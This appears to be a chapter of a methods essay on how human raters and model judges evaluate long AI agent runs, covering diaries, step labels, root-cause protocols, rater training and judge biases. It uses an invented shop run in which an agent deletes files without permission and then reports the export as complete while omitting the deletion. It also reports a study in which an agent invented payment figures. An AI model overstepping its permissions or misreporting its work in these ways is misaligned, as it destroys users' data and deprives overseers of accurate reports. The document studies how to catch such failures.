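The review *Performance Appraisal Process Research in the 1980s* divides the rater's work into gathering, storing and retrieving information. Diaries mainly support storing and retrieving. For agent runs, they help at the remembering or recording stage, where behavioural anchors help little. Having to write things down may also make raters read more carefully and notice more. But raters must still decide how much each entry should count.

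Raters who work from memory need a diary or step-by-step record, because later events can change their opinion of earlier ones but not the notes they took at the time. In *Effects of Subsequent Performance on Evaluations of Previous Performance*, later lectures changed people's opinion of an average lecture when they rated it after a delay.

A diary is a short list of the steps that matter in a transcript, with their numbers. The transcript is already a complete record, but a rater who reaches step 60 has no time to reread the previous 59, so the rater uses the diary to find where to look again.

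### Field experiments in two organisations

The main workplace test of diaries comes from two field experiments in different organisations, which Angelo DeNisi and Lawrence Peters published in 1996. One tested structured diaries, in which supervisors sort their notes under set headings, for example by employee, instead of just by date. The other tested structured recall, in which supervisors keep no diary but write down what they remember in an organised way before rating anyone.

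In both organisations, supervisors who used these aids remembered more about their employees' work. Their ratings were lower on average and distinguished more clearly between employees and between each employee's strengths and weaknesses. They also had a better opinion of the appraisal process.

The experiments grew out of a long research programme. *A cognitive approach to performance appraisal* (DeNisi, 1996) describes more than 30 experiments on how raters search for, organise and recall information, including laboratory studies of diary keeping. The diaries were meant to help raters organise what they knew and preserve it.

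The field results have two main limits. First, DeNisi and Peters measured how high the ratings were and how well they separated people, but not how close they came to reference scores. Leniency and spread are weak evidence of accuracy, although lower ratings may well be more accurate because managers tend to inflate them. Second, the aids made supervisors spend more time thinking about their employees, which could have helped even without the notes.

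Latham and Mann (2006), in *Advances in the Science of Performance Appraisal*, report general agreement that studying raters' thought processes had not been productive. They say this is partly because the many laboratory experiments ignored what appraisers wanted to achieve with their ratings. This objection is weaker for agent runs, because raters have little reason to please an agent. But paid raters have a reason to finish quickly, and might fill a compulsory diary with trivial entries.

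### What raters write down

The diary itself can be biased. Balzer (1986), in *Biases in the recording of performance-related information*, examined whether what raters record is influenced by their initial impression and by how central the appraisal is to their task. Both could matter for transcripts. A rater who trusts an agent after ten good steps might record only what fits that opinion, or only what is surprising. Either way, the balance of good and bad entries would be a poor guide to the run. An engineer who reads a run mainly to fix a bug, and only secondarily to rate it, will probably record what helps with the bug.

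Liking may also influence ratings. *Interpersonal affect and performance appraisal* (Varma, DeNisi and Peters, 1996) is a field study of the role that supervisors' feelings towards their employees play in appraisal. A correlation between liking and ratings doesn't prove bias, since supervisors may like the people who do good work. Good diaries could strengthen the correlation by making the ratings follow the work more closely. Someone who works with the same agent every day may come to like or dislike it too.

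Diaries also don't protect raters from contrast effects, such as an average performance looking better after poor ones. Maurer and colleagues (1993), in *Diaries, Checklists, Evaluations, and Contrast Effects in Measurement of Behavior*, found such effects in the diaries and checklists themselves, so the raters' comparisons had already affected what they recorded. In the first study, keeping a diary may even have strengthened the effect on the final ratings. Checklists did better in the second study but didn't remove the effect. A project whose raters keep diaries should still give each rater the runs in a different random order.

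Keeping a diary raised ratings in a small classroom experiment. For a master's thesis, *The Effect of Diary-Keeping on Performance Appraisal Rating Levels*, Cisneros (1996) divided 72 students of one professor into three groups. One group noted a positive and a negative teaching behaviour every day, another rated the professor's teaching every week, and a control group rated the textbook every week. At the end of the course, the diary keepers rated the professor highest and the control group rated him or her lowest. The difference was statistically significant on six of nine measures.

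Cisneros chose a professor with a reputation for excellent teaching, and suspects that the diaries made the ratings more accurate. This would reconcile the result with DeNisi and Peters's, because notes could lower ratings that are too generous and raise ones that are too low. But the thesis had no reference scores either, so leniency remains possible. The students can't have based their ratings just on counts of good and bad entries, since every diary had to contain equal numbers of each.

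### Recording evidence and revising a score

Cisneros's weekly raters scored the professor repeatedly, while the diary keepers wrote down events. This difference matters for long agent runs because repeated scoring can cause recency bias.

In *The independence of evaluative and item information* (Dreben, Fiske and Hastie, 1979), students who rated a person after every item of information gave the latest item the most weight, as the belief-adjustment model predicts for short series. They did so even when they had to do maths problems or an unrelated rating task before the next item.

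An experiment with four items can't show how large the effect would be over sixty steps, but it is a reason not to ask raters for an updated overall score after every step.

Suppose a rater of the invented shop run keeps a running score from 1 to 5 for care with files. The score is 5 until step 21, when the agent deletes the invoice templates and the rater lowers it to 2. The repair around step 40 impresses the rater, who moves the score a third of the way back to 5, to 3. After the confident summary at step 60, the rater moves it a third of the remaining distance, to about 3.7. The rater has now removed more than half of the penalty, although nothing since step 21 has made the loss any smaller.

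Another rater gives no score while reading and writes, "Step 21: deleted invoice templates. Not requested, no backup." The entry is still clear an hour later, when the rater finishes reading and gives the run a 1 on the scale for acting within permissions. If the agent had restored the folder at step 45, this rater could have added that to the entry, while the first rater would have had to guess how many of the deducted points to give back.

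None of the students in the 1979 experiment took notes, so the experiment doesn't prove that notes prevent recency effects. Raters who write good notes could still read the last few notes most attentively. A direct test could use the reversed-order transcripts described earlier, which present ten independent jobs in two orders. One group of raters would revise an overall score after every job, another would write a note after every job and rate once at the end, and a control group would read without notes and rate once at the end. If notes help, the note-takers' ratings should depend least on the order.

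Murphy and Balzer found that students rated lectures more accurately from memory the next day than right after watching, which raises a more basic doubt about detailed records. A general impression can be valuable, and a rater with too many details to consider may lose it. A project could ask raters for a one-sentence impression at the end of the run, separate from the entries and scores.

### Labels on single steps

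Step labels became well known through work on mathematics. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people label about 800,000 steps in a language model's solutions as positive, negative or neutral. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to select one of many solutions to each problem. The selected solution was correct for 78% of problems, compared with 72% for a reward model trained only on whether the final answers were right.

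The score for a whole solution was the product of the estimated probabilities that each step was correct. This tends to give longer solutions lower scores. If every step has an estimated 99% chance of being correct, a solution scores 0.90 with ten steps and 0.55 with sixty.

Raters labelled each solution only as far as its first mistake. This saves time and suits mathematics, where one wrong step usually makes the rest wrong. It wouldn't suit agent runs, because agents can repair their mistakes and make several unrelated ones. A rater who stopped at the misread request in step 8 would never reach the deletion in step 21.

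Raters of agent runs usually keep reading after they find an error, as the raters for *TRAIL* did. But the resulting list of errors doesn't show which ones made the run fail.

### Marking the root cause

The protocol in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* was designed to show this. Ten graduate students in AI labelled runs in which agents had operated a desktop computer for about sixty steps on average. They read the task, all the actions and the screenshots, and marked every criterion for the task as pass or fail. If the run had failed, they also marked:

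- the root-cause step, which is the earliest action that the agent never undid and without which it could still have completed the task
- the type of error, from a list of twelve
- the step at which the agent first explicitly recognised its own failure, or nothing if it never did.

The students had to cite the steps that supported each label, so a colleague could check a label without reading the whole run.

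In one of these runs, the agent was reviewing a user's subscriptions when, at step 14, it skipped seven real payment profiles and invented the charges. The false figures went into a saved memo and, 50 steps later, into a draft post. A rater who looked only at the post could see that the figures were wrong, but not where they came from or that the memo was wrong too.

The recognition step shows how long the agent continued without reporting a problem. Errors of perception, planning and stopping, which made up about four-fifths of the root causes, stayed hidden for a median of 17 steps, and 60% of them surfaced only at the final step. Raters therefore can't rely on the agent's comments to learn when something has gone wrong.

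In the shop run, the root cause is step 8, and the recognition step stays blank because the agent never noticed its error. The supporting steps would include those where it wrote tests based on its own misreading. The deletion at step 21 gets no label, since the agent could still have built a correct export afterwards. The protocol was designed to explain failures, so raters have to record side effects separately if a project needs them. The protocol also marks only the earliest of several fatal errors, so correcting the root cause may not be enough to make the run succeed.

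It is unclear how reliable the root-cause labels are. A second student independently labelled 30% of the runs from three of the agents, and a third student settled any disagreements. But the published kappas only measure agreement on whether the agent completed its task. The raters for *LongRCA Bench* answered a similar question about the decisive error, and they often named different steps.

The study also offers indirect evidence that the labels are useful. The researchers put agents back into their own failed runs at 2,250 points and let them continue. Without help, the agents completed 102 of the tasks. They completed 145 when they received a message that an earlier step contained an error, and 226 when the message also included the labelled step, the application and the error type. Labels on random steps would hardly have helped this much. But the application and error type may have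 been enough, even if the labelled step was wrong.

For a stricter test, researchers could replace the action labelled as the error with a correct one and let the agent continue from there. If the agent then succeeded much more often than after a correction at some other step, the label would probably be right. Researchers can often do this by restoring a saved copy of the agent's computer from any step, although they could not rerun an employee's year in the same way.

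### From step records to an overall rating

Once the raters have their entries, they still have to combine them. If each rater decides how to do this after reading the run, recency and halo can return at this stage. A project can prevent much of this by writing down the rule before anyone reads a run. The entries for the shop run might look like this:

| Step | What happened | At the end of the run |
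|---|---|---|
| 8 | Reads "withdrawn consent" as "closed their account" | Not corrected; the export depends on it |
| 21 | Deletes the invoice templates without being asked | Not restored; no backup |
| 40 | Repairs a fault in how the shop stores dates | Still works |
| 60 | Says that the export is complete and omits the deletion | Not corrected |

An invented rule for turning them into ratings could be:

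1. The task passes only if the finished work meets every requirement in the request. A mistake that the agent has fully repaired doesn't count here.
2. The rating for permissions is the level of the worst action.
3. The closing report fails if it contradicts or omits an important entry.
4. Good work raises the rating for code quality, but can't make up for a failure under the other headings.
5. The run is acceptable only if the task and the report pass and permissions get at least a 4.

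Under this rule, the shop run fails the task, gets a 1 for permissions and fails on its report. It gets credit for the repair but is unacceptable overall. Someone who thinks the rule is too strict can change the threshold and recalculate every rating from the same entries, which would be impossible if the raters had recorded only final scores.

*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* uses two simpler rules. A run succeeds only if it meets every criterion, and its partial score is the weight of the criteria it met divided by the total weight. Suppose the shop run has four criteria: the page exports a file (weight 2), the file leaves out the customers it should (3), unrelated files are intact (3), and the summary is complete (1). The agent meets only the first, so its partial score is 2/9, or 22%.

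The students also followed rules about evidence that other projects could copy. A claim doesn't count if it appears only in the agent's final message, so the agent would get no credit for the confident summary at step 60. A criterion doesn't count as met if the agent later undid the work that met it.

Requiring a run to meet every criterion makes the verdict sensitive to small rating mistakes. The tasks in one check of the ratings had about 18 criteria each. If a rater misjudges each criterion 2% of the time, independently of the others, a perfect run has only about a 70% chance of passing (0.98¹⁸). A run that misses one criterion has about a 1% chance of passing by mistake. In that check, people and a model judge agreed on 90.5% of individual criteria. Each passed 29 of the 245 runs, but only 22 runs passed with both. A second look at every run that fails on only one criterion would catch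 many of the errors.

### What a sum of steps misses

The simplest rule is to score a run by its share of good steps. In the shop run, steps 8, 21 and 60 are faulty and the other 57 are sound, so the run scores 95% even though it exported the wrong customers and destroyed a folder.

The sum is so misleading partly because later steps depend on earlier ones. After the misunderstanding at step 8, the agent may write every line of code correctly and still build the wrong thing. Marking all those later steps as faulty would be just as misleading, because it would count one misunderstanding dozens of times. An entry for step 8 that lists the affected steps avoids both problems.

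The result also depends on how the software divides the run into steps. In another run from *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, an agent waited 96 times for a command to finish while the screen showed an idle terminal. That could count as 96 faulty steps or one long mistake.

Omissions are harder to record because there is no step to label. For example, the shop's agent never asked the owner what "withdrawn consent" meant and never made a backup before deleting files. The form therefore needs a place for things the agent should have done but didn't. To fill it in, raters have to think about the task as well as the transcript.

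Raters who label each step separately can miss damage that two steps cause together. For example, an agent might save a test file with customers' addresses in a private folder, then make that folder public twenty steps later so that a shop's website can load images from it. Each step looks reasonable on its own. A final check of what the agent changed, such as a list of all the files that anyone can now open, would find the leak more reliably than even careful step labels.

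### How long the records take

Step-by-step records take much longer than overall ratings. Multiplying the published times per run by 200 gives a rough estimate of the difference for a 200-run project.

| Work | Minutes per run | Hours for 200 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Checking for false statements (*Beyond Final Answers*) | 8–12 | 27–40 |
| Reviewing errors that a model had flagged (Pisupati and colleagues) | 20–30 | 67–100 |
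| Labelling every step (*TRAIL*) | 30–40 | 100–133 |
| The same, with four rounds of verification (*TRAIL*) | about 120 | about 400 |

The runs in these projects differ in length and difficulty, so the rows don't show exactly what each method adds. *TRAIL*'s runs were also fairly short, with about 13 model or tool calls each, and labelling took two to three minutes per call. At that rate, labelling a sixty-step run would take between two and a quarter and three hours. This is probably an upper estimate, because many steps of a coding agent are quicker to read. A rater with half an hour for the same run has 30 seconds per step.

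Few projects have enough rater time to label every step of every run, and they don't need to. In a project with 200 runs, raters could spend half an hour on each and record only the events that matter, which would take 100 hours. Other raters could then label every step of 20 randomly chosen runs. At about 2.6 hours per run, this would take another 52 hours, compared with 520 hours for all 200. The project could then use the 20 runs with both kinds of record to count how many serious events the shorter notes had missed.

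## Training raters to a shared standard

Rater error training is the simplest way to try to reduce rater errors. A trainer explains leniency and halo, shows what ratings with these errors look like, and tells raters to avoid them. The psychologists John Bernardin and Earl Pence found in 1980 that trained raters gave lower scores and that their scores for separate qualities were less alike, but that their ratings were no more accurate.

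The raters had apparently replaced one habit with another. Suppose an agent run deserves a 4 for following instructions, for care with files and for code. A rater who has just heard about halo might worry about giving three 4s and change them to 3, 4 and 5. The new scores show less halo but are less accurate. *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats*, a technical report, likewise concludes from earlier research that error training reduces the classic errors but has virtually no effect on accuracy.

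Instructions to raters of agent runs can cause the same problem. If raters are told to use the whole scale and every run in the batch is poor, some runs will get high scores they don't deserve.

### How frame-of-reference training works

In 1981, Bernardin and Ronald Buckley proposed an alternative, frame-of-reference training, which teaches raters what good and bad work looks like instead of what good and bad ratings look like. In experiments, a session often lasts about 45 minutes and has five steps:

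1. The trainer defines each quality and reads the scale aloud.
2. The group discusses which behaviour belongs at each level.
3. Everyone rates a practice case, preferably one that is good in some respects and poor in others.
4. The trainer puts everyone's ratings next to the reference scores.
5. The trainer explains why the case deserves those scores.

The invented run for the online shop would make a good practice case. Its reference score for acting within permissions is 1, because the agent deleted the only copy of the invoice templates. Suppose Ana and Ben both score it 4, Ana because she missed the deletion and Ben because he thinks the sound steps outweigh it. Chloe scores it 2 because she assumes there is a backup.

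Each trainee needs a different explanation. Ana has to learn how to find deletions, Ben has to learn the rule that the worst action sets the level, and Chloe has to learn to check for a backup. The trainer can't tell Ana's mistake from Ben's from their scores alone, so trainees should also write down their evidence.

Raters should also practise on the form they will use later. *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats* reports experiments in which agreement was higher in the groups whose training matched their rating format.

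### Evidence from rating people

Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, pooled the early experiments and compared how four kinds of training affected halo, leniency, rating accuracy and observation accuracy. Frame-of-reference training improved rating accuracy by 0.83 standard deviations. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average trained rater was more accurate than about 80% of untrained ones.

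*Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) covered more than four times as many studies and found a smaller gain of 0.50, which puts the average trained rater above about 69% of untrained ones. The larger body of data makes this the better estimate, and the gain is still useful.

The gain from training depended on how researchers measured accuracy. It was largest for how accurately raters reported the specific behaviour they saw and for Borman's differential accuracy, which is based on the correlation between a rater's scores and the reference scores. The correlation doesn't show how strict a rater is, so a project that publishes success rates should check separately whether training brings its raters to the right level of strictness.

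Four experiments, including the one by Hoffman and colleagues, suggest that training helps mainly by making raters less generous to poor performance. The 471 students in these experiments watched the same two 15-minute videotapes, in which one manager handled a meeting well and another handled one badly. Trained and untrained students gave the good manager similar scores, but the untrained students were more generous to the poor manager on five of six scores. If the same is true of agents, training matters most for bad runs, which safety reviewers need to catch. But with only two tapes, something else about the poor manager could explain the difference.

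The untrained students in those experiments also had no practice tape, so practice alone might have caused the gain. McCusker and Hauenstein (2017), in *Rater training*, tested the parts of the method separately and used a stricter control group. They found that practice ratings and feedback improved accuracy and that the content of the training added no further improvement. A project short of time would therefore lose less accuracy by cutting the lecture than by cutting the practice cases.

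A randomised trial with 47 surgeons found no significant effect of training. But a trial that small has only about a 40% chance of detecting a gain of 0.50, so the result is only weak evidence against the method.

A bigger weakness is that very little of the evidence comes from people doing their jobs. The typical participant is a student who rates a few short videotapes soon after training. Roch and colleagues found no clear difference in benefit between types of participant, which is reassuring, but ratings made so soon after training can't show whether the benefit lasts for months.

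Raczynski (2014), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training*, studied a setting closer to everyday work, the scoring of essays in a large writing assessment. Raters who trained at their own pace became as accurate as those who trained in a group, and group training took more time and money. If this result carries over to rating AI work, self-paced training would suit the many raters who are scattered across the world. The study compares two forms of training, so it doesn't show how much either one helps.

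### Training for the Remote Labor Index

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe one of the fuller training programmes for raters of AI work. They gave AI agents 240 freelance projects, such as product designs, animations and architectural plans, that human professionals had already completed. The raters decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the professional's.

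Before they started, raters had to go through instructional videos and documents, which covered four things:

- **The client's point of view.** Raters should judge whether a client would accept the work, not whether they like it themselves.
- **The human reference deliverable.** The professional's work sets the standard, including its flaws. If the professional left out something minor, raters shouldn't penalise the agent for leaving it out too.
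- **Common failures of AI.** Examples are unreadable text in images, objects that look different from one file to the next, and ordinary images where the client had asked for vector graphics.
- **A fixed workflow.** Raters read the client's brief, study the professional's work and only then open the agent's. They have up to 20 minutes and stop early if they find a flaw that makes the work unusable.

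Mazeika and colleagues revised the instructions and audited the raters until agreement reached at least 85% on a sample of projects. With the final instructions, agreement was 94.4%.

They don't describe practice cases with reference scores, the best-supported part of frame-of-reference training. The professional's work partly makes up for this, because raters see an example of acceptable work for every project they judge.

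The 94.4% agreement is weaker evidence of a shared standard than it looks, because the six agents' success rates averaged only 1.75% and raters who rejected everything would always agree. Even two raters who each accepted 5% of the work at random would have passed the 85% threshold. If both raters in each pair accepted every deliverable that counted as a success, and the 5.6% of disagreements concerned other deliverables, then each rater accepted about 4.6% of the work. Chance alone would then produce 91% agreement, and kappa would be 0.36. Other ways of dividing up the same figures give a lower kappa, although it could be higher if later audits overturned many acceptances.

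Besides measuring agreement between raters, Mazeika and colleagues audited every acceptance. Two of them also rated 50 random projects and found no good work that the raters had rejected. With only 50 cases, the true rate of such mistakes could be as high as 5.8%. At that rate, the best agent would have succeeded on about 8% of projects instead of 2.5%. Mazeika and colleagues also expected raters to agree less as agents improve, because many of the flaws in 2025 were glaring.

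These raters judged finished work, not agent runs. A professional's export page would help a rater see that the shop's agent exported the wrong customers, but would not reveal the deleted templates. The rule about stopping early also works better for judging the whole deliverable than for finding side effects.

### Feedback on missed defects

No one appears to have published a comparison of trained and untrained raters of long agent runs. The nearest experiment, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), tested whether people notice faults in a coding agent's work. The 36 participants, who all knew some Python, each had the agent write six short functions in two rounds of three. In each round, one function was correct, one visibly failed its checks, and one passed its checks despite a defect. Between the rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had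 turned out.

The table shows how far participants got with the silent defects.

| What participants did | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Checked more than the study required | 92% | 91% |
| Examined a risk related to the task's requirements | 50% | 63% |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 42% | 57% |
| Recognised the defect | 31% | 54% |
| Fixed the defect | 28% | 51% |

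Participants checked equally often in both rounds, but their checks were more useful in the second. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not. A trainer who explained this after the first round would give the kind of feedback that frame-of-reference training calls for.

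The improvement in fixing defects remained significant after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for differences between tasks. But every participant got the feedback, so practice could also explain the improvement. Suspicion could also explain it, since one participant said the results suggested there might be a trap in the questions. Participants' average confidence hardly changed, from 4.17 out of 5 before the feedback to 4.09 afterwards, so a rater's confidence is a poor sign that training has worked.

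Alertness may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the latter group, so the true difference may be much smaller. If the difference is real, a project should spread its practice cases over the whole rating period instead of using them all on the first day.

### What trained raters of agent runs still miss

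In *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), four people with software engineering backgrounds practised on examples with reference labels and on whole agent runs. Three of them then independently labelled 536 failed runs. For each run, they marked every type of problem that applied, chose the main one and picked the earliest step at which something needed correcting.

All three raters picked the same step in 74% of runs, but they gave the same complete label in only 39%. They had the most trouble deciding whether an agent was repeating itself or had stalled (kappa = 0.37).

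The fourth person then reread each run with the three labels at hand and made the final decision. They changed 23 of the 210 labels on which all three raters had agreed, and added 123 problem types that no rater had marked for that run. Of these additions, 86 were repeated or stalled work. The fourth person may have been wrong in some cases, but the changes suggest that trained raters can overlook the same things, particularly faults that they can see only by comparing several steps.

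It isn't clear how much the training helped. The raters for *LongRCA Bench* agreed on the decisive step much less often, but they rated different runs and had different instructions.

A direct test would divide raters into two groups that rate the same practice runs. After each run, one group would see the reference scores and an explanation, and the other would get no feedback. Both groups would then rate new runs with known mistakes, and researchers would count the mistakes each group found and its false alarms. The test would need about 64 raters in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.50 standard deviations. Most projects employ far fewer raters, but a smaller test could still detect a larger gain.

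### Finding reference scores for long runs

The main obstacle is that someone has to know the right answers before the training starts. Many AI projects avoid the problem by having raters discuss a few cases with one another:

- Pisupati and colleagues had all three raters label the same 15 runs first. A senior annotator later reviewed their work from time to time and gave feedback.
- The three raters in *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) scored five conversations with voice agents, then went through their disagreements with a moderator.
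- In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), graduate students agreed on the success of phone agents' runs 88.4% of the time and settled the remaining cases by discussion.

Discussion among raters can expose an ambiguous instruction, and it takes little effort. But if the group settles on the view of its most persuasive member, the raters have no reference score to check that view against.

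*SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of AI tutors, comes closer to the full method. For each of 11 kinds of risk, raters studied a safe response, an unsafe one and a borderline one, with an explanation of each label. They then labelled 15 or 30 practice responses, discussed their disagreements and had to match at least 80% of the reference labels before they could start. The test is so short that a rater who would match only 70% of labels in the long run has a 16% chance of passing with 30 responses and a 30% chance with 15.

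These were short texts, and reference scores for agent runs take longer to produce. The three experts in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) had two hours of training and then spent 68 minutes on each case, comparing two ways of evaluating an agent. If scoring a run took as long, three experts would need a combined 34 hours for ten practice runs, plus time to settle disagreements. That time is easier to justify in a large project, because every new rater can use the same ten runs.

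Experts may also disagree about the answers. For *ATBench* (2026), graduate students with a background in agent safety labelled 50 unsafe runs using the benchmark's own definitions. Two of them matched its final labels for the source of the risk in 82% and 86% of runs, but matched its labels for how the agent failed in only 70% and 60%. Some of the mismatches may be errors in the final labels, in which case a trainer who used those labels without question would be correcting raters who were right.

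Checks of the final state take less work and are often conclusive. In the shop example, a list of changed files would show that the templates are gone, and a test based on the owner's explanation would show that the export contains the wrong customers. These checks provide reference scores for task success and some side effects, but they can't show at which step the agent misread the request or whether its closing summary was clear.

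With planted errors, the trainer also knows where each error is. In the voice-agent study, 57 of the 209 items were deliberately altered clips, and the raters didn't know which ones. Altering an agent run is harder, because later steps depend on earlier ones. If someone edits a deletion into step 21, the agent may still open the deleted folder at step 35. One possible solution is the replay software by Luan and colleagues, which reconstructs a recorded run up to a chosen step, adds an instruction and lets the agent continue from there. They use it to repair failures, but a trainer could use it to cause one, and the rest of the run would then be consistent with the mistake.

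Planted errors are only a partial answer key because the run may contain other mistakes, and a trainee who finds one should get credit instead of a mark for a false alarm. Planted errors also differ greatly in difficulty. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed the silent defect 75% of the time in one task and 8% in another. Training that uses only easy defects would make raters look better than they are.

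Known cases can also show whether raters keep to the standard after training. In *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), raters labeled the sentiment of online comments, 2% of which had known labels. Raters whose agreement fell too low had to stop, retrain and qualify again. At that rate, a project with 200 agent runs would have only four known cases across all its raters, so it would need a much higher share.

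### When the reference scores are wrong

Training can teach raters to miss the same mistakes the experts miss. Suppose three raters each have a 50% chance of noticing a subtle mistake. If they work independently, at least one of them will notice it in 87.5% of the runs that contain it. Suppose the experts overlooked this mistake in the practice runs, and the trainer tells the raters who reported it that they were wrong. If the raters accept the correction, none of them will report the mistake again. Their agreement about it will rise to 100%, but the project will no longer detect a mistake it used to catch in most of those runs.

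Training can also teach raters a standard that conflicts with the one behind the reference labels. In *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026), a text-labelling project, two coders trained on 90 labelled pairs of texts and then labelled 30 new pairs as a test. After training, the coders agreed with each other more but still rarely matched the reference labels, mainly because they applied a strict rule and the reference labels came from an earlier, looser one. The two rules differ on more than half of the test pairs, and further training couldn't settle which rule was better.

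In the shop run, too, an expert might treat the repair to the date storage as unauthorised when the owner would have welcomed it. The owners of the affected systems should therefore help set the reference scores for permissions, as well as the scale itself.

Trainers can reduce the risk by treating each disagreement with the answer key as a possible error in the key. When a trainee reports a problem that isn't in the key, someone should check the transcript and the final state before marking the trainee wrong, and correct the key if the trainee is right. The project can also have people who didn't write the key plant some of the test errors. If trained raters find errors planted by the key's writers much more often than equally difficult ones planted by others, they have probably learned little beyond what those writers look for.

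## Model judges as second readers

A language model can support a human rater by acting as a second rater, scoring the run independently so that someone can compare the two results. It can also read the run first, then summarise it and propose labels for the person to check.

A model used as a second rater helps at the noticing and scoring stages. If a person rating the invented shop run misses the deletion at step 21 and the model reports it, the disagreement prompts someone to recheck the transcript. A model used as a first reader also helps with noticing by pointing to steps worth reading, and its list of events can replace some of the rater's own notes. But the rater sees the model's opinion before forming one, so the model can influence how the rater combines and scores the evidence.

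### Strictness and changes of version

Models have rater errors too. The largest test so far used student essays, not agent runs. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, fixed the hypotheses and methods in advance and then made 110,571 calls to 12 models from four companies. (Sunkavalli posted the plan publicly only after collecting the data, so outsiders can't confirm its date.)

All 12 models scored 977 Brazilian essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, the most lenient model scored 30 points above the human scores and the strictest scored 189 points below them. Yet the models' correlations with the human scores all fell between .47 and .56, so choosing a judge by correlation would not show how strict it was.

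Trained human raters differed in severity much less than the models did. On four sets of English essays, the average scores of two trained raters were about 1% of the scale apart, while those of the strictest and most lenient of eleven models were 15 to 33% apart. Eleven raters will usually have a wider range than two, but the standard deviation of the models' severity was still 8 to 15 times the estimate from the two human raters.

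A project can correct part of the difference with a sample of human scores. One strict model, Nova Lite, wrongly failed 56% of all the Brazilian essays, judging by the human scores. After a correction based on 100 human-scored essays, it still misjudged about a quarter, wrongly failing 10% and wrongly passing 16%. The correction doesn't transfer well, because rewording the English instructions changed how the models ranked by severity, and some models' severity shifted between the Brazilian and English essays. A project that rates agents would have to measure severity on its own runs with its own instructions.

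Severity also changed in all five version changes that Sunkavalli tested. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points, and moving from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised it by 125. A developer who updated the judge halfway through a project could mistake such a shift for a change in the agent, just as micro1 could have misread its interview scores when a stricter reviewer joined. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. The smallest shift, 19 points, required about 100 essays. One company withdrew access to an older model during the study, so developers should score their fixed set before they need the comparison.

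Asking the same model several times doesn't fix its disagreement with human raters. Most of the models' scores were nearly reproducible from a single call, but on three of the four English sets, even the best model was further from the human scores than two trained people were from each other. The models had no room to write out their reasoning before scoring, and doing so might have changed the results.

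### An open question about halo

Sunkavalli also measured halo by using a Rasch model to account for each essay's overall quality and each rater's severity, then measuring how similar a rater's scores for separate qualities remained. The planned comparison suggested that model judges show at least as much halo as trained human raters. But the models scored Brazilian essays and the people scored English ones, and the two groups scored different qualities.

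Sunkavalli then had the models score the same qualities of the same English essays as the human raters, and the result reversed.

| Essays | Median halo among the models | Halo of the two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| English set 7 | .19 | .36 and .47 |
| English set 8 | .37 | .53 and .59 |

Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, partly because the second comparison was made after the first result was known. The halo figures also depend heavily on which ratings go into the Rasch model. The same people had figures of .00 to .26 when it included only human ratings, but .36 to .59 when it also included ratings from the 11 model judges. One likely reason is that the model judges then dominate the estimate of how good each essay is. A person who thinks more highly of an essay than they do will score it above that estimate on every quality, which looks like halo.

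A simple way to reduce halo in model judges is to have them score each quality in a separate call. When six of the cheaper models did this, median halo fell from .31 to .16. Less halo doesn't guarantee better scores, but Tan, Jaggi and colleagues (2026) found in *Project KALEIDOSCOPE* that judges performed substantially worse when they had to score several qualities in one prompt. A human rater would have to reread the run for each quality to get the same separation.

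### Length, order and faulty tool calls

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tests model judges by damaging a good answer in a known way and asking them which version is better. The correct verdict is therefore known without any human labels.

The published results cover one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and ten short texts in each of four languages. When repeated sentences made the damaged version longer, the model preferred it in 3 of 40 verdicts in English and 10 of 40 in Hindi. Reversing the order of the two versions left the model's verdict unchanged for only 63% of pairs in English and 48% in Swahili.

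For agent runs, KC proposes nine kinds of damage but reports no results. Three of the proposed measures are:

- **Preference for length:** how often a judge prefers a run with redundant steps added at the end.
- **Invented tools:** how often it rejects a run that contains a call to a tool that doesn't exist.
- **Wrong arguments:** how often it rejects a run in which a tool call has an incorrect or missing input.

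These measures would probably make judges look better than they are. If someone changes the city in a weather request but leaves the original result in place, the request and the result no longer match. A real agent that asked about the wrong city would get that city's weather and build on it, so nothing in the later steps would look odd. Likewise, everything after the misreading at step 8 of the shop run is consistent with it.

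None of these tests changes the order of steps within a run, so they can't detect recency or primacy effects. The reversed-order transcripts described earlier would work for models too, and would be easier to use than with human raters, because the same model can score both orders without remembering the first.

Labels saying who did the work can also influence a model judge. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) gave five models pairs of summaries written by the same language model, with one summary in each pair falsely labelled as the work of an older kind of system. The labels moved between 29% and 51% of verdicts towards the summary they favoured, compared with verdicts on unlabelled pairs. A second rater should therefore see neither the agent's name nor the human rater's score.

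### How a proposed label anchors the person who checks it

People who start from a suggested answer tend to stay too close to it, a bias psychologists call anchoring. A plausible label is a strong anchor because a rater who would have chosen a different one may still find it acceptable. Correcting a label also takes more effort than accepting it.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 crowdworkers marked the themes in quotations from community discussions, some with labels suggested by a model and others without help. The suggestions changed which labels people chose and made them more confident, but saved no time. In the main experiment, people with suggestions took 66 to 79 seconds per quotation, compared with 54 seconds for those without, although they also had to answer a question about the suggestions.

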